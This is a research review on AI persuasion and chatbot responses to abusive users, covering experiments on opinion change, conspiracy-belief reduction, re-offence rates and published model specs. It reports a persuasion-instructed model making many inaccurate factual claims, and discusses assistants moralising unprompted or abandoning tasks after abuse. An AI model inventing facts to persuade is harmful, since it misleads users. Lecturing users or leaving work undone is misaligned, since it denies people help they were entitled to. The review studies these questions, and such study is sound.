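In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change Americans' opinions about immigration in one study (1,862 people) and politics in the classroom in another (1,819 people). One group read a generic message, and a second read one tailored to their background and politics. A third had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued against their opinion. A fourth had a six-turn motivational interview, in which GPT-4 asked questions and reflected the answers back. The researchers told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments in the interview, so that people would have to persuade themselves. Everyone else read or chatted about board games.

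Argyle and colleagues found that the approaches generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and none was clearly the best. They had predicted that the interview would work best and the generic message worst, but the interview was often the weakest, and its effect on opinions about immigration was not statistically significant. Each study was large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points between approaches, so any advantage of interviewing people this briefly is probably smaller than that.

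GPT-4 wrote much the same things whether it was trying to make someone more liberal or more conservative, because it worked with whatever people said. The interviews still changed opinions on classroom politics somewhat, which fits the theory that people can talk themselves into changing. But six typed turns leave little time to find any mixed feelings, and someone with firm views on immigration may not have any.

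People who changed their opinions rarely became more respectful towards those who disagreed with them. Respect rose only after the two kinds of conversation about classrooms, in which GPT-4 often argued for tolerance. The colleague could likewise accept that the panel chose fairly and still think the person who objected to the remark is self-righteous.

### Deep canvassing or facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger comparison, with 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to supply facts and evidence, tell stories, or appeal to the person's moral values. The deep canvassing instruction was to draw out the person's views and listen to them before offering any arguments.

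Supplying information moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction, which specified no particular strategy. Deep canvassing, which starts with listening, was significantly less persuasive than the simplest instruction.

This was a limited test of what canvassers do on doorsteps. The researchers treated storytelling as a separate strategy, but Kalla and Broockman's conversations about immigration had no detectable effect without stories. A chatbot has no experiences of its own to share, although it can pass on other people's. Conversations averaged only nine minutes, so a model that spent several turns listening had less time to present evidence. Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion.

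When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. If a chatbot invents statistics about women in management, the user has a good reason to ignore its correction.

Tests of more recent models have confirmed that a large number of facts can be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, including professional fundraisers and four world debating champions. The models, which were told to supply information, beat every group. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.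 However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so those who relied on facts may have been the ones who were good at arguing from them.

A randomised part of the experiment provides better evidence. The models normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching. Their factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of how much they had learned fell by 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of feeling understood fell by 7. The drop in facts is the more likely explanation for the lost persuasion, but the experiment can't completely separate its effect from that of feeling less understood.

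Most of the change in opinion was temporary. Among people who answered a survey 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Removing the facts or the rapport

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. The model responded to the evidence each person gave for their belief, and belief fell by about 20%. The effect was still present two months later.

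The model was also very polite, so people could have been responding to its manner. In *Just the facts*, the same three researchers tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. Belief fell even when the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and even when participants knew that its purpose was to change their minds. The only version that failed was the one in which the model had to persuade people without counterevidence. With about 160 people per version on average, the experiment could easily have missed small differences between versions, but losing the whole effect is a large difference.

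Rand told Nieman Lab that in another experiment he and his colleagues instructed the model to stop building rapport and just present the facts, and "it still works just as well". Santoro and colleagues similarly found that a canvasser's story was equally persuasive with or without good listening.

Giving people a list of facts may not be enough to change their minds. After someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, some Democrats thought the attempt was fake and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 such people. Those who discussed their theory with a language model afterwards believed it 0.38 standard deviations less than those who read a fact sheet or discussed something else.

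Questions can help an AI address a particular person's reasons for a belief. In the design that Costello and colleagues introduced, people describe their theory and the evidence for it before the model replies. Without those answers, the model would lack the information it needs to rebut their particular reasons. But every participant has to answer the questions, so these experiments don't show how much asking them contributes to changing people's minds.

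Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot that asked people about their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and then about their doubts, without offering any facts. Belief fell slightly, but no more than among people who wrote down their reasons or doubts without a chatbot. The study had no comparison group that did neither, and it used only statements that people had rated at least 6 out of 10. Unusually high ratings tend to be lower the second time anyway, so some or all of the drop may have had nothing to do with the questions. Belief did not change significantly among the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere.

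### When the belief is also a prejudice

The experiment closest to correcting an offensive remark comes from *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues. They recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave evidence against it. A second group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, and a third talked to the model about working from home.

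After the discussion, people's confidence in their theory was 13 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than in the group that talked about working from home, and 9 points lower than in the group that only read the statement. So the statement alone reduced confidence by about 4 points. The statement is similar to saying only "That's sexist", while the model's evidence is similar to explaining what is wrong with a remark.

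The beliefs of participants who made openly antisemitic remarks to the model did not change significantly less than those of other participants. But the conversation was somewhat less effective for participants with the least favourable views of Jews.

The conversation did not improve attitudes towards Jews on average. But among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings of Jews by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the control conversation. The researchers estimated that around half of this immediate change remained a month later. A simpler comparison of the groups at that point showed no significant difference among these people, so it is uncertain whether the improvement lasted.

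The model did this without appealing to empathy for the target, which shows that facts can reduce prejudice, at least briefly, when the prejudice rests partly on a false claim. The colleague's remark also contains a claim about why the manager got the job. A chatbot can find plenty of evidence about who controls world events, but it has no information about what the hiring panel discussed.

### From opinions to actions

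A tactic that changes people's opinions may not change their behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested on 14,779 UK adults whether conversations with AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two studies, people who had discussed a petition with a model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had discussed something unrelated.

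Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, where it added 16.2 points. Encouraging people to plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies added 23.7. In both studies, the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. But the researchers could compare only 15 versions in one study and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate relationship between changing opinions and getting signatures.

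The models changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who already did. The second result resembles research on if-then plans, which help most when people already want to change. But signing a petition takes a minute and happens once, while the colleague would have to remember to hold back weeks later, in a bad mood, when the subject of the manager comes up again.

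None of the eight strategies relied on empathy toward the user. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested empathy on its own in a six-week study of exercise coaching on WhatsApp. The study compared three versions of a chatbot built with GPT-4o. All three regularly asked how the user's last two days had gone and suggested exercise that fitted their circumstances. One was told not to show empathy, and another showed whatever empathy GPT-4o normally would. The third looked for comments such as "I could have done better" and answered them much as a sympathetic health professional might.

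The 13 participants struggled to tell the chatbot versions apart, and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. But their average daily steps increased more with the more empathetic versions, and their intention to follow the chatbot's advice grew faster with the most empathetic one. Research on receptive wording usually finds the reverse, with people liking the corrector better but showing little sign of behaving differently. With so few participants, however, one person's holiday or injury could account for much of the difference in steps.

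Li and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a chatbot helped smokers think about quitting. The smokers felt more ready and more confident when the chatbot reflected back what they had said than when it did not. These results are only self-reported feelings, and the smokers, like most clients in motivational interviewing, had their own health at stake.

People's ratings of a chatbot's empathy can also be misleading. In another of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children by giving concrete facts about what donations achieve. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the model increased the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. People also rated the model as more empathetic than the fundraisers, although its instructions were to give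 facts. They may have rated it highly on everything, including empathy, because it had convinced them.

### Knowing that the corrector is an AI

It is reasonable to expect people to be less defensive with a chatbot, because it has no social standing and nobody else needs to know that they backed down. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected this too in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited people in the UK and the US who disliked the COVID-19 vaccines and had them discuss a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. They told some participants they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable.

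Belief fell almost twice as far among participants who thought they were talking to a person as among those who knew it was an AI. Those who knew considered the AI less neutral and felt more strongly that it threatened their freedom and self-image, but they did not report significantly more counterarguing, one of the usual signs of reactance.

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. This weakens the comparison because it may have removed the most suspicious people from only one group. The exclusions in Chaney and colleagues' experiment about the nurse may have done the same.

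Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no such difference. They told 955 people they were talking to either an AI or an "expert", and beliefs fell by similar amounts in both groups. Only 45% of those talking to the "expert" clearly described it as human afterwards, so this was a weaker test. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people care more about the source when the subject is their health, or because people have become warier of chatbots.

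Suspicion of political bias seems to matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Before the conversation, the researchers warned some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. A stronger warning also included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

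| Experiment | What participants heard | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot and colleagues | "You are talking to an AI" | 7 points out of 100 |
| Ballot and colleagues | "You are talking to a person" | 13 points out of 100 |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | No warning | 1.20 points out of 4 |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party | 0.93 points out of 4 |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, with the photograph | 0.86 points out of 4 |

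The stronger warning reduced the effect by 28%. People who read it wrote and argued more, which looks like reactance. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how much the warnings affected them. A vaguer warning, that models have biases which companies try to correct, reduced the effect less than either warning about the opposing party.

Even after the stronger warning, the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect, so a good explanation may still persuade a user who distrusts chatbots. But these participants heard about the bias from someone else and then discussed rent control or trade deficits with the chatbot. If a chatbot tells a user who considers chatbots "woke" that a remark is sexist, the user may take the correction as proof of bias.

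### Volunteers and people who have just offended someone

Nearly everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. Argyle and colleagues required participants to complete all six turns. In the 2025 comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they enjoyed the discussion. But more than 40% of the people whom Boissin and colleagues assigned to a conversation dropped out before the end of the study.

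A user who makes a disparaging joke about women while asking for help with a job application wants help with the application, and can ignore the chatbot or close the window if it starts a conversation about the joke. Listening and rapport might help keep such a user talking, but the experiments can't show this because they mostly measured opinions among people who had already agreed to talk and stayed to the end.

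The volunteers also had no remark to defend. The researchers had asked for their opinions, and in most cases nobody called those opinions offensive, so the volunteers could move a slider from 80 to 65 without admitting that they had insulted anyone. The user who made the remark about women would have to accept that they shouldn't have said it, which is a judgement of their conduct as well as their beliefs. Rabb and colleagues came closest to this when they told some people that their belief was dangerous, but that was the group that received no explanation.

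Finally, the models did best when they had a false claim to answer, such as "They only hired her because she's a woman." If the user just calls the manager an insulting name, there is nothing to fact-check.

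## How chatbots answer users who insult them

Users also insult chatbots themselves. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) found abuse in about 5% of 600,000 conversations with US customers, most of it sexual. Users who do this are rarely stating a belief that the chatbot could disprove. Researchers first studied which replies onlookers approved of, and then which ones made users stop.

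### Which replies onlookers preferred

Cercas Curry and Rieser condensed the abuse into 109 typical remarks and tried them on 17 chatbots, including Alexa, Siri and five bots designed for sexual conversation. Crowdworkers then rated the replies for appropriateness, which the researchers defined as acceptable behaviour at work. Polite refusals, such as "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", scored highest, averaging 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving no answer came second. Telling the user off averaged 0.42, and flirting with the user or insulting them back averaged 0.34.

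Polite refusal was the most popular strategy with raters, but it scored only about a third of a standard deviation higher than telling the user off. Ratings also depended on what the user had said. Telling the user off ranked third as a response to a sexualised insult but eighth as a response to a question about the chatbot's gender or sexuality. Raters aged 45 or over disliked jokes much more than younger raters did. The 2018 version of Alexa refused politely only 2% of the time.

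These raters judged the chatbot's manners. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledged that researchers would have to study people using a chatbot to learn which replies stop abuse, and that the best reply probably depends on the user and the kind of abuse.

Hyojin Chin, Lebogang Molefi and Mun Yong Yi (2020) had participants verbally abuse chatbots. Each participant talked to one chatbot that avoided the subject, one that showed empathy and one that retaliated, and reported their feelings after each conversation. They felt less angry and more guilty after talking to the empathetic chatbot, and considered it the most competent. They considered the avoiding chatbot the least appropriate and least competent.

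Chin and colleagues chose guilt and shame because earlier research had linked these feelings to less aggression. But guilt seldom explained the improvement in the stereotyping experiments by Chaney and colleagues. Chin's participants were also told to insult the chatbots, and a person who feels guilty about being rude on request may have little in common with someone who does it for fun. Cercas Curry and Rieser had raised this objection to an earlier study by Chin and Yi.

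### What real users did next

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot that Stanford University researchers built for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which Alexa users could say "let's chat" and talk to a university team's chatbot. When a user said something offensive, the chatbot gave one of several scripted replies, and the researchers measured the re-offence rate, the share of users who said something else offensive later in the same conversation. Half of the conversations lasted less than about two and a quarter minutes.

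Three members of the team, Li, Soylu and Manning, then published a larger analysis, *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (2021). They collected 13,276 offensive conversations between May and August 2020. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual.

| Strategy | Example | Re-offence rate, 2020 paper | Re-offence rate, 2021 paper |
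|---|---|---|---|
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 52% | 95% |
| Asking why, with the user's name | "Why did you say that, Peter?" | 64% | 95% |
| Avoidance | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 55% | 92% |
| Avoidance, with the user's name | "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter." | 39% | 94% |
| Avoidance and a new topic | "I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?" | 58% | 47% |
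| Avoidance, with the user's name and a new topic | "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter. So, who's your favorite musician?" | 35% | 41% |
| Confrontation and a new topic | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then the musician question | 57% | 47% |
| Empathy and a new topic | "Sorry to disappoint", then the musician question | 46% | 43% |

In the larger analysis, suggesting a new topic lowered the rate of repeat offences by far the most. When the chatbot didn't suggest one, users who offended again nearly always did so immediately, and the few who didn't left after about one more turn. When it avoided the remark and suggested a new topic, users who stopped offending stayed for about 13 more turns. They had many more chances to offend again, so shorter conversations can't explain the lower rate.

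The smaller analysis found no such benefit from a new topic alone (58% compared with 55%), and its rates without one were far lower. The researchers used different lists of offensive phrases for the two papers, which may be part of the reason. In both papers, the best strategy was to avoid the remark, use the person's name and change the subject.

In the 2020 paper, this combination clearly did better than empathy or confrontation. Its lead over empathy in the 2021 paper was much smaller, at 2.6 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much a result is likely to vary by chance, depends on the re-offence rates and the number of conversations with each strategy:

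√(0.406 × 0.594 / 860 + 0.432 × 0.568 / 1,814) ≈ 0.020

The 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the two strategies may be equally good. The chatbot also never combined empathy with the user's name, which might have worked better than either alone.

It is also hard to judge how much using the name helped, because the chatbot could use it only with people who had agreed to give it. These people may be more cooperative. When the chatbot offered no new topic, they offended again just as often as others, but they may have been more willing to accept a new topic when it offered one. Paranjape and colleagues suspect that the name has the opposite effect in "Why did you say that, Peter?" because it gives users a reason to defend themselves.

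### Questions, empathy and objections on Alexa

Li and colleagues had hoped that asking users why they had insulted a chatbot would make them reflect. After reading the answers, they concluded that the question invited people to repeat the abuse, and recommended that chatbots never ask it. Similarly, research on medication counselling found that patients asked about not taking their medicine mostly gave reasons for not taking it.

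But the experiment tested questions under unfavourable conditions. "Why did you say that?" sounds like a reprimand and doesn't refer to anything specific the user said. In the version that Paranjape and colleagues describe, the chatbot replied "OK" to whatever the user answered and moved on, and such inattention can make a question backfire. The chatbot also never proposed a new topic alongside the question, because the researchers didn't want it to ask two things at once. Asking why raised the re-offence rate by only 3 percentage points compared with plain avoidance, the other reply without a new topic.

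Some of that increase may come from how the researchers counted. Their software treated any message containing an offensive phrase as a new offence, even if the user was repeating the phrase to explain honestly, "I said it because…". Most sexual remarks also gave users nothing to explain, unlike the colleague's belief that the new manager got the job because she is a woman.

The empathetic reply was also unusual because it sympathised with the user's wish to have a sexual conversation with a voice assistant. The chatbot said it would have talked about the subject if it could, and added, "Sorry to disappoint." Users who heard this re-offended slightly less than those whose remark the chatbot avoided (43% compared with 47%), when both replies were followed by the same kind of new topic. The difference was statistically significant only before correction for the number of tests. Many people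 would think such a small reduction doesn't justify apologising to someone who has just made a sexual remark.

Before offering a new topic, the chatbot sometimes confronted the user by calling the remark "very suggestive" and adding that it wasn't something to talk about. This made no detectable difference to re-offending, and the conversations lasted about as long. It seems a chatbot can object briefly without provoking more abuse, as long as it gives the user something else to talk about. The objection didn't reduce abuse either, but it was only one mild sentence in response to sexual remarks, mostly directed at a machine.

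### Why approval and re-offence disagree

Onlookers preferred polite refusals such as "I'd rather not talk about that", but these did badly with real users. In the larger analysis, when the chatbot refused this way without introducing a new topic, another offence followed 92% of the time. Deliberately changing the subject helped most on Alexa but came only sixth in Cercas Curry and Rieser's ratings.

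This is partly because they rated different changes of subject. Their example was "We were discussing you, not me", which is more a retort than an invitation to change the subject. The two measures also capture different things. An onlooker thinking about how people should behave at work wants a dignified reply, but whether the user says something offensive afterwards depends partly on whether the reply leaves them anything better to say.

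A low re-offence rate doesn't necessarily mean that users regretted their insults. Someone who has just been asked about their favourite musician will probably name one, and has little reason to return to the insult. The researchers measured offences only within the same short conversation, so a user could have started again the next day. By this measure, a chatbot that ended the conversation after the first insult would have a re-offence rate of zero.

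For the same reason, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), a review of the risks of chatbots, warns against relying only on whether users offend again. It discusses these experiments under the "yea-sayer effect", in which a chatbot responds inappropriately to offensive content, for example by seeming to go along with it. Changing the subject can look like acceptance. Li and colleagues had this concern about their own best strategy because Alexa has a female voice by default. They feared that if it passed over users' sexual remarks, those users would learn that women let such remarks go. Chin and Yi (2022), in *Voices that Care Differently*, similarly argue that if a chatbot doesn't handle abuse properly, people may carry the habit into real life.

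These worries are reasonable, but a re-offence rate can't show whether they are justified. Testing them would require following users for weeks to see how they treat people, and comparing users whose insults the chatbot objected to with users to whom it only offered a new topic.

### How current assistants respond

The Alexa chatbot chose from lists of prepared sentences, whereas current assistants write a new reply each time and usually have a task to do. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what eight models wrote when a user became steadily more abusive. Each conversation began with a harmless request about coding, facts, planning or writing. The next four messages moved from frustration to an insult, then personal abuse, then sustained abuse, all about the same task. In July 2026, the researchers ran 48 such conversations with each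 model, half in English and half in Chinese.

Guey and colleagues measured five things separately, because most people would call several quite different replies a refusal. They counted a chatbot as leaving if it announced that it would not continue and gave the user no way to resume, and as stepping back if it paused or withdrew without leaving. They also recorded whether it said help was still available, whether it did any work related to the task, and whether it set a boundary by responding to the user's tone. One reply could do several of these at once. For example, "I can help, but I will not engage with insults" sets a boundary and offers help without doing any work on the task.

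The table shows how often the models' last replies, which followed the worst abuse, did each of these things.

| Model | Left | Stepped back | Said help was available | Did some work | Set a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 100% | 17% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 100% | 15% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 83% | 79% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 23% |
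| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 31% | 13% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 100% | 92% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 52% | 23% | 15% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 50% | 33% | 38% |

Claude Fable 5 almost always objected to the user's tone and always said it could still help, but it seldom did any work in the same reply. Grok 4.5 objected in three quarters of its replies and did some work in 92% of all its replies, so at least two thirds of them did both. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the conversation half the time, typically with a reply such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and never commented on the abuse.

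That reply gives the user no idea what they did wrong, so it has the same weakness as changing the subject without objecting. It also leaves the task unfinished, so a user who wanted a program fixed might well prefer a reprimand from Grok.

With 48 conversations per model, the percentages are uncertain. Gemini's true rate of leaving could plausibly be from 36% to 64%, and a model that never left in these conversations could still have a true rate of up to about 7%. But the differences between models were far too large to be due to chance, and Gemini still left most often when the researchers dropped any one of the eight scripts.

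None of the eight models left the conversation in the first three turns. Across all eight, they left in 4 replies in the fourth turn and 62 in the fifth. The rates were almost the same in English and Chinese. In a smaller comparison, where users stayed frustrated but made no personal insults, models left in 1 of 64 conversations. This suggests that they were reacting to the insults and not just to a long, unhappy exchange, although the wording of the two sets of messages also differed in other ways.

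Three other language models sorted the replies, and people checked a large share of them. The models' labels matched the people's fairly well for leaving but less well for stepping back, so the second column is less reliable than the first.

Guey and colleagues did not record empathy, apologies, humour or moral condemnation, so their results don't show how often current assistants use the tactics that Kim and colleagues recommended for ProsocialDialog, or whether the boundaries were kind or severe. The study also can't show how users would react, because the "user" was a script that sent the next insult whatever the model had written, even if it had written that it was leaving. In three of the four conversations where a model wrote in the fourth turn that it was leaving, its next reply did not repeat this.

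One guess based on the Alexa results is that returning to the task after a short objection might work well with real users. People may stop being abusive when they have something else to talk about, and the task is something they already want to discuss. Solving it might even remove the reason for their anger. But Alexa users were often just trying Alexa out for fun, whereas someone who swears at an assistant over broken code is probably upset about the code. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 came closest to this approach, and researchers could compare it with stepping back by randomly assigning real users to one or the other.

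### What the companies ask of their assistants

Companies that make assistants publish rules on how they should treat users, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first version, from 2024, included the default "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate", but that the next default was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". An assistant could follow both by objecting to a slur without arguing about the opinion behind it. Similarly, when people confront a speaker, they usually change what the speaker says more than what the speaker believes.

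In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support people's agency, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. An assistant could reasonably take this as a reason to mention the new manager's side of the story.

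OpenAI removed much of its style advice at the same time. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the loss of passages on kindness and loving humanity, which he considers more than matters of style.

In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, OpenAI wants the model neither to aim only for the user's immediate approval nor to decide privately what the user "really" wants, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can point this out and help the user think again, but the user makes the decision. Twitter's prompt to reconsider offensive tweets also left the decision to users.

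This reasoning depends on what users would want if they thought about it longer. It works for a colleague who would be ashamed of the remark about the manager by the next morning. If the colleague would happily repeat it, the model has to rely on the manager's interests instead, which may conflict with what the user wants.

Users can also ask for rudeness. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when a user asks for a "roast", a string of comic insults, the model should generally put this request above its default rule against abuse. The model can set the rule aside because the user has agreed to be the target. If the colleague asked for a roast of the new manager, the manager would not have agreed to it.

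Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its equivalent document a constitution and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list unrequested lecturing or moralising as a fault of overcautious assistants. They also want Claude to feel free to set boundaries when users insult it or keep abusing it. The Decoder quotes another passage, in which they ask Claude to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them."

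Together, these passages allow an assistant to object to how a user treats it but discourage it from trying to improve the user's character. The benchmark gives a rough idea of how far such documents determine what models write. Claude Fable 5 set boundaries almost every time. But GPT-5.5 nearly always carried on, while GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, left the conversation in almost a third of its last replies. Both GPT models predate the October 2026 Spec, so these results don't show whether OpenAI's newer rules have made its models more consistent.

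### Ending the conversation

Anthropic has also given some Claude models the ability to close an abusive conversation, rather than just write that they are leaving. Roth reports in *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations* that the company introduced this ability for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as a last resort, for users who keep asking for harmful content after the model has refused several times and tried to redirect them. The user then can't send more messages in that conversation but can start another.

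Anthropic's stated reason for letting its models end abusive conversations is to guard against possible harm to the models, not to correct users. The company doesn't know whether its models have welfare, meaning experiences that can go well or badly for them, but it had seen what it called "apparent distress" in such conversations. Ending the conversation would protect a model that has welfare, much as leaving the room would protect a person, and it spares the company some pointless exchanges even if the models have none.

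Ending the conversation is unlikely to teach the user much. It does signal that they went too far, which changing the subject doesn't, but it comes after many attempts, gives them no alternative and lets them try again in a new window. The people most likely to trigger it have already ignored several refusals, so they are probably the hardest to influence anyway.

The feature also affects what users think they are talking to. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* criticises Anthropic for describing Claude as having a sense of self, discomfort and wellbeing, and argues that treating software like a person carries risks for users. On this view, an assistant gives users a false impression if it objects to insults as a hurt colleague would. "I'll help with the code, but please drop the insults" avoids this problem because it makes a request without claiming to be hurt.

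### Whether an assistant should correct users at all

The main argument for correcting users is that an assistant can't avoid sending some message. If a user tells a chatbot that their manager got the job because she is a woman, and the chatbot helps write a complaint without objecting, the user may take this as agreement. Kim and colleagues made the same point about neutral replies. When someone insults a voice assistant in the kitchen, a child may be listening and will hear whether the assistant objects.

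Objecting to an insult is also less risky for a chatbot than for most people, who could lose a friendship or a comfortable working life. In the Alexa experiment, a brief objection followed by a new topic led to no more abuse than saying nothing about the insult.

The first objection to an assistant correcting a user is that it may lack what philosophers call standing, the right to blame someone for something. A person can be correct that a remark was wrong and still lack standing, perhaps because it is none of their business or because they do the same thing themselves. A colleague who works with the new manager has some stake in how people talk about her, but an assistant doesn't belong to the office, won't have to live with the consequences, and has usually heard only one side. It will also write insults for users who ask to be roasted, which weakens its standing to criticize other people's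 manners.

A chatbot's opinions about manners come from the company that makes it, and it applies the same rules to everyone who uses it, including people in places with quite different customs. A colleague who corrects people too eagerly annoys one office, but a mistake in a chatbot's rules affects its corrections everywhere.

Mistakes about individual remarks also matter. The software that triggered the Alexa chatbot's replies was deliberately cautious, but about one in twelve of the remarks it caught were not overtly offensive. Current models understand context much better, but a user may be quoting someone else, describing abuse they have received or joking about themselves, and would then have good reason to resent a lecture.

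Users may resent being corrected by a chatbot, since people in an experiment by Ballot and colleagues felt more threatened by a corrector they knew to be an AI. A user who came for help with a spreadsheet hasn't agreed to have their behavior corrected, and if the assistant keeps correcting them, they can switch to one that doesn't.

The argument about standing is strong against blame but weaker against other kinds of objection. An assistant doesn't need the right to judge the colleague to decide what it will write. If the colleague asks for a complaint saying that the panel chose the manager because of her sex, the assistant would be helping to make an unsupported accusation that the manager may read. It can say, "I'd leave out her sex unless you have evidence that it played a part. The other candidate's experience is a stronger argument." This is also good advice about the complaint the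 colleague asked for.

Insults aimed at the assistant differ from insults aimed at other people because it is uncertain whether they hurt anyone. Asking the user to empathize with the assistant makes little sense if it may have no feelings, and it shouldn't pretend to have them. The assistant can briefly ask the user to stop and then continue the task, which barely interrupts the user and avoids the impression that any behavior is acceptable.

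The assistant has the least reason to correct the colleague when they are only venting and don't want anything written. The manager won't see the conversation, and the colleague may have chosen a chatbot to avoid saying these things at work. But if the colleague then asks whether they are being unfair to the manager, they have invited an opinion, and the assistant can answer honestly without lecturing.

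## Chatbots and automated replies aimed at people who post abuse

When an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT corrects people, they have usually come to it for something else. Researchers have also built chatbots that approach people who have just posted abuse on social media, either by inviting them to a private conversation or by replying under the post. These experiments have an advantage over ones where AI models argued with paid volunteers, because the participants had really posted something offensive and the researchers could often see what they wrote next.

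### An invitation to talk

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried private conversations on Reddit, a site made up of separate communities with their own moderators. They contacted the moderators of 58 communities, seven of which agreed to take part. A user qualified if the community had removed one of their comments and Perspective, Google's software for rating toxic language, also gave the comment a high score. The two conditions still let in some harmless remarks. One of the ten removed comments in the paper's random sample is a joke about having taught "mine", apparently a pet, to swear.

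Between August 2023 and April 2024, a bot sent invitations to 7,393 of these users. It said that it was a bot, mentioned the research and offered no payment. Of the users invited, 893 (12%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 340 to control groups, which had no conversation, and 553 to one of five chatbots. The chatbots ran first on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later on GPT-4.

In the first wave of the experiment, which lasted until December 2023, all three chatbots quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" One then explained why the comment was inappropriate, another told stories about the harm such comments do, and the third talked about the community's rules and how most members behave. In the second wave, one chatbot opened by asking what makes online conversations productive or unproductive, and the other asked whether the user had ever behaved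 online in ways they weren't proud of.

The researchers instructed all five chatbots to be kind and empathetic. The chatbots also often suggested better ways to argue, such as giving evidence or listening to the other person, though they weren't instructed to. Many users therefore encountered all three tactics that Kim and colleagues had recommended: a question, empathy and an alternative. This makes the experiment one of the closest tests of the advice as a whole. But it can't separate the tactics' effects, because every chatbot asked a question and was instructed to be empathetic.

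### Asking why, or asking something broader

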